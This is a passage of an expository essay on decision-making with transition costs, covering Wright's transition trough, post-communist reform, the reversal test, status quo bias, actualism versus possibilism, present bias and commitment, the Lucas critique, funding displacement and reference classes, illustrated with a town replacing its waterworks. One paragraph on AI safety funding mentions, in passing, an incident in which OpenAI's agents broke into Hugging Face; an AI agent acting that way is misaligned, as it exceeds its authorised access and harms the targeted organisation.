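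The sociologist Erik Olin Wright developed the argument in *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), taking the term "transition trough" from Przeworski. He makes generous assumptions. A socialist party wins a large majority in a democratic election, has the power to carry out its programme and meets no violent resistance. He then compares three possible paths for the material welfare of the median person, whose support the party would need to stay in office:

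- on the "fantasy path", life improves at once
- on the "pessimistic path", the economy collapses and never recovers to where capitalism would have taken it
- on the "optimistic path", living standards fall and later rise above what they would have been under capitalism

Wright dismisses the fantasy path for any complex economy. A break with capitalism would disrupt supply chains, credit and prices before anything could replace them. Investors who saw it coming would move their money out, so some of the interim cost would come before the plan began.

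On the optimistic path, Wright's trough ends when living standards overtake those under the old system. In the town, this happens in year 5, when the water becomes better, but residents don't recover their losses until year 10. The trough in his diagrams is therefore shorter than the time workers must wait to recover their losses.

The middle of the trough is politically dangerous because the optimistic and pessimistic paths look alike there. In year 3 of construction, a resident who trusts the engineers and one who thinks they are incompetent have both seen three years of bad water. Opponents can truthfully say that things are getting worse, while supporters have to point to a future nobody can observe. Wright adds that if the government takes equality seriously, the middle class will suffer a deeper and longer fall than the working class, even if it remains richer throughout. Its members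 are therefore likely to desert the coalition first. The government then either loses the next election or holds on to power by undemocratic means, which Wright thinks would destroy the democratic socialism it set out to build.

Applied to the waterworks calculation, his argument is that completion is unlikely because the interim cost is high. A council that treats the two as separate risks will be too optimistic.

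Wright considers three replies. The trough might be short. Capitalism might enter a long decline, making the trough shallower by comparison. Or people might value democratic participation and solidarity enough to put up with hardship, especially if the transition gave them more of both. The second reply could matter a lot in the town's case. If the plan is compared with the engineers' forecast of failing pumps, the loss during construction is 130 instead of 160, and the plan breaks even in year 7. But Wright sees no convincing theory that predicts a long decline of capitalism. He adds that even when average wages stagnate, most individuals earn more as they get older, so a worker's own prospects without the change may be better than the average suggests. He also doubts the trough would be short, because investors have pulled out in response to much milder threats, and he finds little historical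 evidence that ideals sustain support through a long economic fall.

His curves are hypothetical, however, and he doesn't estimate the depth or length of the trough. The curves show that refusal can be rational, but whether it is depends on numbers that nobody had.

### Eastern Europe's valley of tears

Kenworthy notes that eastern Europe began moving in the opposite direction, to capitalism, less than a decade after Przeworski's article. This transition was a major test of Przeworski's argument. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who had helped design several of the reform programmes, forecast a temporary period of hardship in *Crossing the Valley of Tears in East European Reform* (1991). He took the phrase "valley of tears" from the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf. Sachs wrote that most people would not see the benefits for several years, though he thought bold and consistent reforms would shorten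 the wait.

Sachs already saw mixed results in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland. Freeing prices had ended chronic shortages, and hundreds of thousands of new businesses had opened. But unemployment had reached 5–10% of the labour force and was still rising, and living standards had fallen for at least part of the population. In Poland, the losses fell heavily on coal miners, small farmers and industrial workers who had supplied the Soviet market, and these groups were calling for subsidies and protection. Sachs feared that weak governments would give in and leave the reforms half finished. He recalled that Ludwig Erhard, two years into his reforms, was widely attacked for creating unemployment, though Germans later credited him with their postwar economic miracle.

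His remedies amount to making the valley shallower and raising the chance of crossing it. He wanted Western governments to increase their aid by at least $3–5 billion a year, partly to strengthen social services. He also wanted the European Community to offer a clear path to membership, so that voters would see painful measures as steps towards something they wanted.

In many countries the fall in output was long and deep. Girardi, Veneziani and Wengle (2023), in *Great expectations*, compare GDP per person at the start of each country's transition with its level fifteen years later. They count Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Mongolia, China and Vietnam as clear successes. Russia and Ukraine remained trapped at low output. Bulgaria did too to some extent, since it had barely recovered after fifteen years and made most of its recovery after starting talks on joining the European Union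 in 1997. In the six transition economies where a 1999 survey found property rights least secure, official GDP in 2000 was still 30% below its 1989 level.

So Sachs was right about the shape of the path for some countries and wrong for others, at least over fifteen years. The figures don't measure what reform cost, though, because they compare output with a starting-state baseline, and the planned economies might have declined anyway. Soviet trade collapsed almost completely in 1991, which Sachs says nobody expected, and that would have hurt Polish factories under any economic policy. On the other hand, a country that takes fifteen years to regain its old level of output still has to make up the income it lost in that time.

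Girardi and colleagues argue that expectations helped to separate the successes from the failures. A factory manager can pay taxes and invest, or hide the profits and send them abroad. Investing is worthwhile only if enough other managers also follow the rules, since otherwise the state can't afford the courts and police that protect an investment. If most managers expect the others to cheat, cheating becomes the sensible choice, and the expectation comes true. An expectation of compliance can also come true, so the same reforms could lead to sustained growth or to collapse.

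The size of the unofficial economy fits this account. Estimates for 1995 put it at 12.6% in Poland and 5.8% in Slovakia, but 41.6% in Russia and 48.9% in Ukraine. But this evidence is only a correlation. Ukrainian managers may have been pessimistic because they correctly saw that their institutions were weak. Girardi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody collected comparable data on expectations in every country when reform began, and that nobody can now properly test whether expectations had an independent effect. They also find the long debate over rapid versus gradual reform inconclusive, which casts doubt on Sachs's confidence that boldness shortens the valley.

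### Testing for attachment to the present

Transition costs can be a good reason to keep an inferior arrangement, but people who simply dislike change can also use them as an excuse. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to distinguish good reasons from *status quo bias*, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence. Many people think such a treatment would make the world worse.

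Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* is to ask people who think raising intelligence would do harm whether lowering it would make the world better. Most will say no, which implies that they think the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would do harm. A quantity that can vary over a wide range has few local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them. People who believe it is should explain why, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord think we have reason to suspect bias.

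Transition costs are one explanation the test permits. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but the cost of switching may exceed the benefit, so someone can oppose the switch without claiming that inches are ideal. Bostrom and Ord also imagine making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and nobody would gain much, so people could reasonably prefer to stay as they are. An opponent of the new waterworks can pass the test the same way. She doesn't want worse water, and she can justify opposing better water by pointing to the four years at 60.

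Bostrom and Ord find this defence weak for intelligence. Schools might have to redesign their curricula, but they often do so for trivial reasons, and the cost would be one-off while the benefit would be permanent. This argument is persuasive, but it leaves out the discount rate and the chance of failure. Even if the new waterworks lasted for ever, its gains would outweigh the cost of building it only at discount rates below about 15%.

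Because people's intuitions about transition costs may be biased, Bostrom and Ord devised a *double reversal test*. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, so surely people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than they ever were unless somebody intervenes. Almost nobody would say that people should add more poison to keep intelligence where it is. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong initial case for using the therapy even if no poison had ever appeared.

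They claim that this test already takes transition costs into account, because people who decide not to restore the poison have accepted the new curricula and everything else that comes with a cleverer population. That seems right for the costs of *adjusting* to the new state, but it isn't right for the costs of *producing* it. Suppose a long drought would cut the old waterworks' service from 100 to 70, and the council builds a new works that restores it to 100. When the drought ends, service rises to 130. Nobody would wreck the pumps to bring it back down, but this shows only that 130 is better than 100 once the works exists. The town has already paid for four years of construction because of the drought. Without a drought, the council would still have to decide whether the improvement justified the construction.

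Bostrom and Ord avoid this difficulty in their example by stipulating a safe, affordable treatment. For a plan that is expensive or disruptive to carry out, the double reversal test is close to a state comparison. It can reveal that someone who claims to oppose the new waterworks because of the disruption actually dislikes the finished building, but it can't determine whether the council should build it.

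Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord should modify their account of the test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also argues that people can meet that burden in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Their paper provides some support for this last criticism. They admit that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. They also describe a local optimum in which someone has exactly the average level of welfare in a society, so making her either better or worse off would increase inequality.

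### How strong is status quo bias?

The test matters more if people often favour the status quo by mistake. Bostrom and Ord cite an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had, although half should have received the item they liked less by chance. Bostrom and Ord concede that this might not be an error, because people may become fond of a mug once they own it.

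They find that explanation less likely for a survey of Californian electricity customers. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred their existing service and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their existing service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service.

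In the classic experiments, published in 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people imaginary decisions and varied which option they described as the current one. Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of these in *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), with American participants recruited online, 311 in a first round and 316 in a second. They judged the original study too small because it had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it reported. In one question, participants divided a commission's road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. Some saw four possible divisions without being told which was current. Others were told that the commission already spent, for example, 70% on cars, and chose whether to keep that division or change it.

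The replications found good support for the bias in three of the four decisions. Xiao and colleagues measured it with Cohen's h, a scale for differences between proportions on which 0.5 is a medium effect. A rise from 25% to 50% in the share of people choosing an option would be about 0.52. These are the effects of describing an option as the status quo instead of as a departure from it:

| Decision | Effect across the four options (Cohen's h) |
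|---|---|
| Road-safety budget | at least 0.44 in the first round and 0.46 in the second |
| Job offers from colleges | 0.27 to 0.75 |
| Investments | 0.16 to 0.47 |
| Colour of a new car | no significant effect in the expected direction in the first round; significant for two colours in the second, at 0.27 and 0.46 |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that imagined transition costs may explain some of the variation. Changing the colour of a car on order only requires telling the dealer, whereas changing colleges means moving house and making new friends, even if the question doesn't mention either. If so, some of what looks like bias is a sensible guess about transition costs that the experimenters left out. But these imagined costs can't easily explain all of it. Participants read in the investment question that the tax and commission costs of switching were insignificant, and they still tended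 to favour the status quo, though the effect was smaller and often not statistically significant. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, may account for part of the rest.

All four questions were hypothetical, so they can't show how often a real town keeps a bad waterworks out of habit. Samuelson and Zeckhauser described a closer case, in which a mining project forced a small German town to relocate. The authorities offered to pay for a new town and let the townspeople choose among several plans. They chose a layout much like the old one, which had grown up over centuries and was probably inefficient. The disruption of moving can't explain their choice, because they had to move whichever plan they picked. They may have chosen it out of bias or because they loved the old streets.

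## Predicting later choices, your own and other people's

When the alternative is a steady service of 100, the new waterworks is worth starting only if the council has at least an 80% chance of finishing it. That chance depends on how councillors vote in later years, whether the contractor asks for more money and what residents do while their water service is poor. Some of these choices are the council's own, and it isn't obvious whether an actor should predict its own future choices or simply decide them.

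### What you would do and what you could do

Philosophers discuss this question through the case of Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith devised it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a version of it famous in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a graduate student needs comments on a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees to write them and does, the student gets a first-rate job, which we can value at 10. If she declines, the student finds a worse reviewer and gets a second-rate job, worth 5. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student gets no job, worth 0. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed to, she would never write them.

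*Actualism* judges an act by what the actor would go on to do, and *possibilism* judges it by the best the actor could go on to do:

actualist value of accepting = V(accept, then what she would do) = 0

possibilist value of accepting = V(accept, then the best she could do) = 10

Declining is worth 5, so actualists say she should decline and possibilists say she should accept. Even when they agree about everything she is able to do, they disagree about whether her predictable failure affects what she ought to do now.

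Under possibilism, an act can be right even if it would lead to disaster. Suppose a missed review would ruin the student's life, so that accepting and not writing is worth −1,000. According to possibilism, she should still accept, although a friend who knew her would surely advise her to decline. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that she won't write. Fred Feldman adds that the best advice is sometimes false. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. These replies are harder to accept when only the actor's own interests are at stake. In Christopher Woodard's example, a nervous flyer would do best to buy a plane ticket and board, but if he bought one he would stay on the ground. It is hard to believe that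 his failure to board would have no bearing on whether he should buy the ticket.

Actualism has the opposite problem, because it lets people escape duties by being unreliable. For example, a murderer could refrain from killing anyone today or tomorrow, but he will in fact kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism requires him to kill one today. Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Giving his spare money to charity tomorrow would be equally good after either, but he will give only if he reads. Possibilism permits the games because he could play and then give, whereas actualism requires the reading because it would lead him to give.

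Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, and their version of actualism seems to imply contradictory obligations. Procrastinate ought to decline, because declining is better than accepting, but she also ought to accept and write, because that is the best thing she can do. Their reply, quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that she ought to decline only because she wouldn't write. If she did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, so she can do everything she ought to do. This requires them to reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

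Their view also makes the answer depend on which options are listed. According to *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they treat choosing the list as separate from evaluating the options on it. If a council would let the old waterworks fail after rejecting a new one, it ought to build the new one when the list is only "build" and "don't build", but it ought to overhaul the old one when the list includes that option. A council that votes only once needs to know which list to use, and the longer one seems clearly better.

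*Securitism* is a middle position, which holds fixed only the conduct that the actor can't settle now. If Procrastinate could resolve today to write, and the resolution would last until the deadline, she should accept and write. If no resolution she could form today would last that long, she should decline. Smith showed why an actor mustn't hold its *present* choices fixed. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck and is about to change lanes illegally without speeding up. If she holds the lane change fixed, she would do better to accelerate. If she holds her speed fixed, she would do better to stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her own lane and hits the truck. She has to compare combinations of lane and speed instead.

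Critics say that securitism still excuses people whose vices are stubborn enough. Its verdict on an act can also change over time. Jacob Ross describes a woman whose character others will corrupt, so that the best future she can secure today includes killing one person five years from now. By then, she will be able to avoid killing anyone. Douglas Portmore's version of securitism permits the killing as part of today's plan but forbids it when the time comes. Ross proposed a more complicated rule to avoid this, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on any of these views.

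Most of these writers assume there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for those who think freedom requires an open future. Even if there is such a fact, in practice an actor usually knows only the probability of each choice. If Procrastinate would write with probability q after accepting, accepting is worth 10q on average, so she should accept if q is above one half.

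When choosing a plan, Procrastinate should rely on the forecast of what she will do, because the student needs comments and gets nothing from her ability to write them. Possibilism is more useful for criticism. Michael McKinsey proposed ranking obligations, so that Procrastinate's primary duty is to accept and write, and her secondary duty, given that she won't do that, is to decline. Likewise, a council that lacks the staying power to finish building could be right not to start, and residents could still blame it for lacking that staying power. But if next year's council has different members, even a possibilist should forecast their votes, because the dispute is only about an actor's own later acts.

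### Planning around your own impatience

Procrastinate may fail through laziness, but an actor can also abandon a plan without any lapse or surprise. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined someone who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time in the way that seems best today, then reconsiders later, when everything has gone as he expected. Strotz argued that he generally won't keep to the plan if the weight he gives a pleasure depends on how far away it is, rising as the date approaches. Champagne on his birthday may matter more to him because of the occasion, which is consistent with keeping to the plan, or because the birthday is now only a day away, which can lead him to abandon it.

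The exception is discounting at a constant rate, where the weight on a date t years away is kᵗ for some constant k. The weight of 1958 relative to 1957 is then k whether he decides in 1956 or 1957, so he confirms his earlier choice. The 5% and 8% discount rates that the council considered are both constant. The choice of rate can affect whether the waterworks seems worth building, but neither rate can by itself make the council change its mind partway through.

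A simple way to represent impatience that does cause trouble is *present bias*, in which the actor gives extra weight to the present over every later moment. With u for how good or bad each day is,

value as judged now = u(now) + β × (sum of u over all later days)

where β is below 1. Let β be one half, and suppose that an effort costing 6 tomorrow would bring a reward of 10 the day after:

judged today: ½ × (−6) + ½ × 10 = +2

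judged tomorrow: −6 + ½ × 10 = −1

So today the actor wants to do the work tomorrow, but tomorrow she won't want to. Her preference changes even though her information is accurate, because the effort is then immediate and counts in full, while the reward still counts half.

Now suppose she must buy materials today at a cost of 1. A *naive* planner expects to do the work, so she thinks the plan is worth +1 and buys the materials. Tomorrow she doesn't do the work, so she loses the 1 she spent. A *sophisticated* planner foresees this and buys nothing. A *resolute* planner buys the materials and does the work because she planned to, and ends up with 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 if we count all days equally. Edward McClennen is the best-known defender of resolute choice. Strotz thought it irrational to follow an old plan only because it used to be the best one. The resolute planner's better result is a good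 reason today to want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to do the work tomorrow, when she will judge the work worse than idleness.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives an everyday example. In February, almost everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, most people would put it off. With β at one half, seven hours now count as 7 and eight hours later as only 4. Naive people can repeat this mistake many times because they always believe they will do the work next time, so even a slight present bias can harm them greatly.

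Foresight usually helps when the unpleasant part comes first, but it can hurt when the reward comes first. Suppose a bottle of wine would give its owner pleasure worth 4 this year, 7 next year, 12 the year after and 20 in the fourth year, and β is again one half. A naive owner waits two years, expecting to get 20, then drinks the wine in the third year because 12 is more than half of 20. A sophisticated owner knows she would drink it in the third year, so in the second year she would compare 7 with half of 12, and drink. She knows this too, so in the first year she compares 4 with half of 7 and drinks the wine at once. Although she predicts her own weakness correctly, she gets only 4, a third of the naive owner's 12.

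Real people seem to be partly naive and partly sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that savers join Christmas clubs, which lock up their money until December, and only someone who distrusts her future self would want that. But people keep predicting that they will have the willpower to stop smoking tomorrow. People also abandon plans for reasons other than impatience. Shefrin (2025) considers people who decide in advance which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold.

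A council with a strong present bias would probably never start the waterworks. Suppose it counts all later years at 30% of the current one. A year before construction, the plan's gain of 80 over a steady service looks worth 24. When the builders arrive, the first bad year counts in full:

−40 + 0.3 × (3 × (−40) + 8 × 30) = −4

So the council postpones, and if it is naive, it postpones again every year. If it had finished the first year, it would have valued continuing at +8, because fewer bad years would have remained. This kind of present bias explains repeatedly postponed projects better than half-finished ones.

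### What binding yourself solves

Strotz took his epigraph from the story of Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Strotz thought that someone who foresees his own disobedience can either bind himself in advance or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. In the example with the effort of 6, a fine of slightly more than 1 for shirking would bind the actor to do the work, and she would never have to pay it. She would give as much as 2 today for such an arrangement. The council with the 30% weight would need a cancellation fee of just over 4 in the first year.

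Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) distinguishes two senses of binding. One is an extra option, such as a contract that settles later choices now. The other is extra willpower, which lets someone carry out whatever she plans. The difference matters when an actor lists its options, because a contract is available only if somebody will write and enforce it.

Binding can help even an actor who isn't impatient. Meacham discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, so that all the offers fit into two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the next ¼, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which lowers her total by 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, because one piece never turns a finite number into an infinite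 one. So she takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after twenty pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne conclude that Eve's inability to bind herself is at fault, not the theory that tells her to take each piece. Meacham rejects the general principle behind this defence, that a theory isn't to blame for bad results that arise only for actors who can't bind themselves. The dispute matters less for a practical planner, because whoever is right, she should look for a way to bind herself before Satan starts cutting.

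But binding makes a plan more likely to happen without making it better. Suppose there is an even chance that the actor learns overnight that the reward of 10 has vanished. If she has bound herself absolutely, the plan is worth ½ × (−6) + ½ × 5 = −0.5 today, and she would do better not to bind herself. A contract that releases her if she gets that news is worth +1. The release has to depend on something she can't fake, or she will use it whenever she feels lazy.

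Burning the fallback is a particularly expensive way to bind yourself. If the builders dismantle the old pumps, later councils will find it harder to give up, but the town will also lose more if they do. With the pumps intact and a 75% chance of completion, the plan had an expected gain of 20, leaving out the cost of keeping them. With the pumps gone, the chance would have to rise to 85% to give the same result:

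0.85 × 80 − 0.15 × 320 = 20

A council that dismantles the pumps to show its determination should have some reason to think doing so will add those ten percentage points. The council also can't bind everyone whose choices matter. A contract may commit a later council to a builder, but it won't stop residents from voting for a council that would rather pay the fee.

### People respond to the policy

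Residents' past behaviour can mislead the council when it tries to predict what they will do. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People choose their behaviour partly in light of the policy they expect, so a statistical relation observed under one policy may break down under another, even if it has been reliable for decades. This is the *Lucas critique*. Its best-known target is the observation that unemployment tends to be lower when inflation is higher. If a government tried to keep unemployment down with permanently high inflation, workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the benefit would fade.

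Households in the town might well respond to a policy of four years of poor water service by digging private wells, even if records show that hardly anyone did so during interruptions of a week or two. The new works would then open with fewer customers to pay for them, and the estimate of 130 a year would be too high.

Economists usually respond by modelling what people want and what they can afford, hoping that these change less than the behaviour they produce. That helps only if the model of people's wants is right. The critique also shows only that a relation may fail, not by how much. If the council planned an interruption of three weeks, the old records would probably still be a good guide.

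In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott applied similar reasoning to government announcements. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting the houses will be better than letting them flood, and a government that cares about its citizens will pay. People foresee this and build. Let an empty plain be worth 0, houses with defences −10 and houses without defences −30. The government prefers an empty plain, but once the houses are there it will choose −10 over −30, so its announcement has no effect.

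The best plan fails because it relies on a threat that the government will have no reason to carry out. It fails even though nobody in this story is impatient or changes their values, and even if the government wants exactly what its citizens want. A government that follows a fixed rule can therefore do better than one that makes the best decision in each situation. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules for this reason, though a rule helps only if people believe the government will keep it.

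The council faces the same problem with its contractor, even if it announces that it won't pay more than the agreed price. Suppose that two years into construction the old pumps are gone and the fallback gives a service of 80. Measured against a steady service of 100 over the remaining ten years, finishing would bring 160 and abandoning would bring −200. Finishing is therefore better by 360, and the contractor could demand extra payments worth almost that much and expect to get them, although the gain from the whole plan was only 80. The council should include these demands in its forecast before signing, keep the old pumps, or hire a contractor who would lose more from a dispute.

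### Displacement

Other people may also respond by doing less of what the actor is doing. If they withdraw a share c of whatever the actor adds, the net addition is

1 − c

for each unit. Suppose the council spends 10 on bottled water during construction, and a local charity that had been handing out bottles cuts its own spending by 6. Then c is 0.6, and the residents have only 4 more than before. If the council's spending attracts other donors instead, c is negative and the net addition is greater than 10.

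The charity still has its 6, however, and will spend it on something. If a unit of bottled water is worth v and a unit of the charity's next-best project is worth w, a unit of council spending achieves

(1 − c) × v + c × w

Displacement wastes nothing if the charity's next project is equally good. It can even help, if the charity does something better.

GiveWell, an American organisation that directs donations to health programmes in poor countries, estimates how its funding changes what other funders do. It calls the effect "funging" when they spend less on a programme as a result and "leverage" when they spend more. Its analysts estimate how likely others were to fund the programme without GiveWell, and what those funders would do with the money instead. These estimates rest largely on judgement, since nobody can observe what another funder would have done. Asking the funders doesn't settle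 it either, because one who hopes that GiveWell will pay has a reason to sound reluctant.

The United States cut its foreign aid deeply in 2025, and cuts on that scale can change such estimates a great deal. Suppose a programme has v = 10 and w = 4, and a grant-maker had put c at 0.6 because an American agency would probably have paid. Each unit was then worth 6.4. If the agency no longer has the money and c falls to 0.2, a unit is worth 8.8. But the cuts can also lower v. For example, mosquito nets do less good if the same agency used to pay the people who handed them out. Two grant-makers who both notice the gap may also each expect the other to fill it. Each then puts c close to 1, and nobody pays for the nets. Talking to each other would help them more than refining their separate estimates.

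### One use and the new equilibrium

An army commander choosing tonight between a drone and a bomber can take the war as given, but a government deciding whether to equip its army with drones has to consider that having them may change how often it goes to war. Ord (2014) argues in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* that people need to consider both the direct effects of a military technology and the new balance it leads to.

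To judge the direct effects, Ord asks what the drones replace. Bombers often fly high to avoid attack, which makes them inaccurate, so drones that replace bombers may well kill fewer civilians. Drones that replace ground troops might kill more. Ord thinks this plausible but notes that early figures from Pakistan for 2004–10 suggest the opposite. Drones killed 17 intended targets for every civilian, compared with 4 for the special forces and 3 for the army. Drones may also replace different things in different countries, so a treaty banning them everywhere could have different effects from a decision by the United States alone to give them up.

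The indirect effect comes from how a country responds when war does it less harm. An *equilibrium* is a state in which opposing forces balance, here a country's willingness to fight and the harm it suffers from fighting. If drones save its pilots' lives, the harm falls, and the country will probably fight more wars until the two balance again. Suppose a technology reduces deaths from 1,000 to 700 per war, and a country used to fight ten wars a century. If it now fights twelve, total deaths fall from 10,000 to 8,400. If it fights fifteen, they rise to 10,500. Total deaths rise if the number of wars grows by more than about 43%, and a study of a single drone strike could not show whether it will.

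Ord thinks this argument has force, but he notes that the lower loss of life in each war is itself a benefit. He adds that some wars may be worth fighting, such as an intervention to stop a genocide, and that the advantage may be temporary, because the other side will get drones too.

Ord also points out that the argument applies equally to battlefield medicine. Ambulances and blood transfusions save soldiers' lives, which reduces the losses from war and so probably makes it more frequent. Few people would consider that medical advances like these might do harm overall, and Ord doesn't claim that they do. He worries that people look for indirect effects only when a technology already seems sinister. Similarly, a councillor who wants the new waterworks is unlikely to ask whether better water will attract enough new residents to strain the supply again.

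The same kind of reasoning gives a simplified model of funding for AI safety work. Suppose AI companies fund safety research until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than a dollar spent on making their systems more capable. An outside donor who pays for research the companies wanted anyway then mostly replaces their spending, so c is close to 1. There may also be a slower response. Alarming incidents, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, make companies and governments more cautious. That caution leads to more safety work and fewer incidents, and then it fades. Work that prevents small incidents might therefore be partly undone later. On this model, donors should prefer work that companies have little commercial reason to fund, such as methods for verifying a treaty.

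This argument relies on incentives and includes no measurement of c. Companies may not adjust their budgets so precisely, and some may pay for safety for reasons other than profit. Governments can also react too late or too strongly to an incident, so the system may spend little time near its balance. Even if total effort didn't change, it could matter who does the work, since a researcher who cares about the danger may look harder for problems that a company would be content to hide.

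The donor doesn't seem to need a separate theory of equilibria. The counterfactual is what would happen if she kept her money, so if companies would then spend more, a correct counterfactual already includes that spending. Equilibrium reasoning is still a useful check, because people who imagine the world without their donation tend to remove the donation and leave everyone else's budget unchanged.

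## Using base rates when you intend to intervene

The council should start building only if it has at least an 80% chance of finishing. It could estimate that chance from the experience of other towns. Suppose 20 towns have tried to rebuild their waterworks and 17 of them finished. The 20 towns are a *reference class*, a set of past cases from which someone takes a frequency to predict a new one, and 85% is the *base rate* of completion in that class. But this council has finished only six of the ten large projects it has started, and the new waterworks belongs to that class too. The council should build if it uses the other towns' base rate, but not if it uses its own rate of 60%.

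Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. One case belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. The council can't solve the problem by choosing the class most similar to its project, because only the project itself matches in every respect, and it has no outcome yet.

Critics usually raise the reference class problem against frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of the other main views have it too. The classical view divides probability equally among the possible cases. The chance of finishing is one half if the council lists "finish" and "abandon", but two thirds if it lists "finish on time", "finish late" and "abandon". On the logical view, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so somebody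 has to choose the evidence. On the propensity view, it measures how strongly a set-up tends to produce a result, and the set-up could be described as "a town rebuilds its waterworks" or "this council rebuilds one".

Subjectivists, who take a probability to be someone's degree of belief, also have to choose among frequencies. A councillor can report that she is 70% confident, but the council has no reason to follow her unless something connects that figure to the facts, and if she connects it to frequencies, she has to choose which ones. Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of finishing can be 85% *given that a town tries* and 60% *given that this council tries*, without contradiction. This explains what the numbers mean, but the council still has to decide which one to act on.

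Doctors face the same choice with individual patients. Jonathan Fuller proposed that they treat a probability as a degree of belief about the particular patient. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this doesn't address the real difficulty of deciding which facts about the patient should count. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions, though they can't solve it for a single case. A ministry with a thousand projects can find out whether its forecasts for small towns are too high on average, but a town that builds one waterworks in fifty years can't do this for itself.

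### Two forecasts from two classes

Someone who only watches an old waterworks needs one forecast of what will become of it. A council that may replace it needs two. Waterworks that nobody replaced provide the forecast for the baseline. Attempts at replacement, including the ones that towns abandoned, provide the forecast for the plan. The council wants the difference:

P(good service if the town replaces the works) − P(good service if it doesn't)

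People often cite a base rate for only one option, as if that settled the decision. "Most waterworks of this age fail within fifteen years" supports replacement only if replacement usually turns out better. Likewise, "most replacements run late" is a reason not to replace the old works only if they would have held up well enough.

The two classes also need to contain similar cases, and they often don't, because people tend to intervene where things are worst. Suppose a region has 100 troubled water systems and enough engineers to help 50 of them. It sends the engineers mainly to systems in severe trouble. Five years later, it counts how many have recovered:

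| | Left alone | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Mild trouble | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Severe trouble | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All systems | 20 of 50 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

The engineers raised the recovery rate by ten points among both the mild and the severe cases. But the overall recovery rate was ten points lower for the systems they helped than for those they left alone, so a town that saw only the totals would turn the engineers away. The overall rate was lower because 40 of the 50 systems they helped were in severe trouble, compared with 20 of the 50 they left alone. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

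To correct for the selection, the region can work out what would have happened to the same mix of cases under each policy. Of its 100 systems, 40 were in mild trouble and 60 in severe trouble, so

all helped: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

all left alone: 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

The two percentages have swapped. A town that knows the condition of its works doesn't need to average. If the works is in severe trouble, the town should compare 20% with 10%. If the town isn't sure, it should weight the two rows by how likely it thinks each condition is.

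This comparison assumes that severity alone influenced both where the engineers went and which systems recovered. If the engineers also preferred towns with competent managers, some of the ten points are due to the managers. Splitting the cases by severity can even be a mistake. If the inspectors rated severity *after* the engineers' visit, the visit might have moved some systems from severe to mild, and a comparison within each row would leave out that benefit. The table would look the same whether the rating came before or after the visit, so the council has to find out how the figures arose.

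Selection can also make an intervention look more effective than it is. A training scheme that admits only the most employable applicants will report excellent results, but many of those applicants would have found jobs without it.

### The inside view and the outside view

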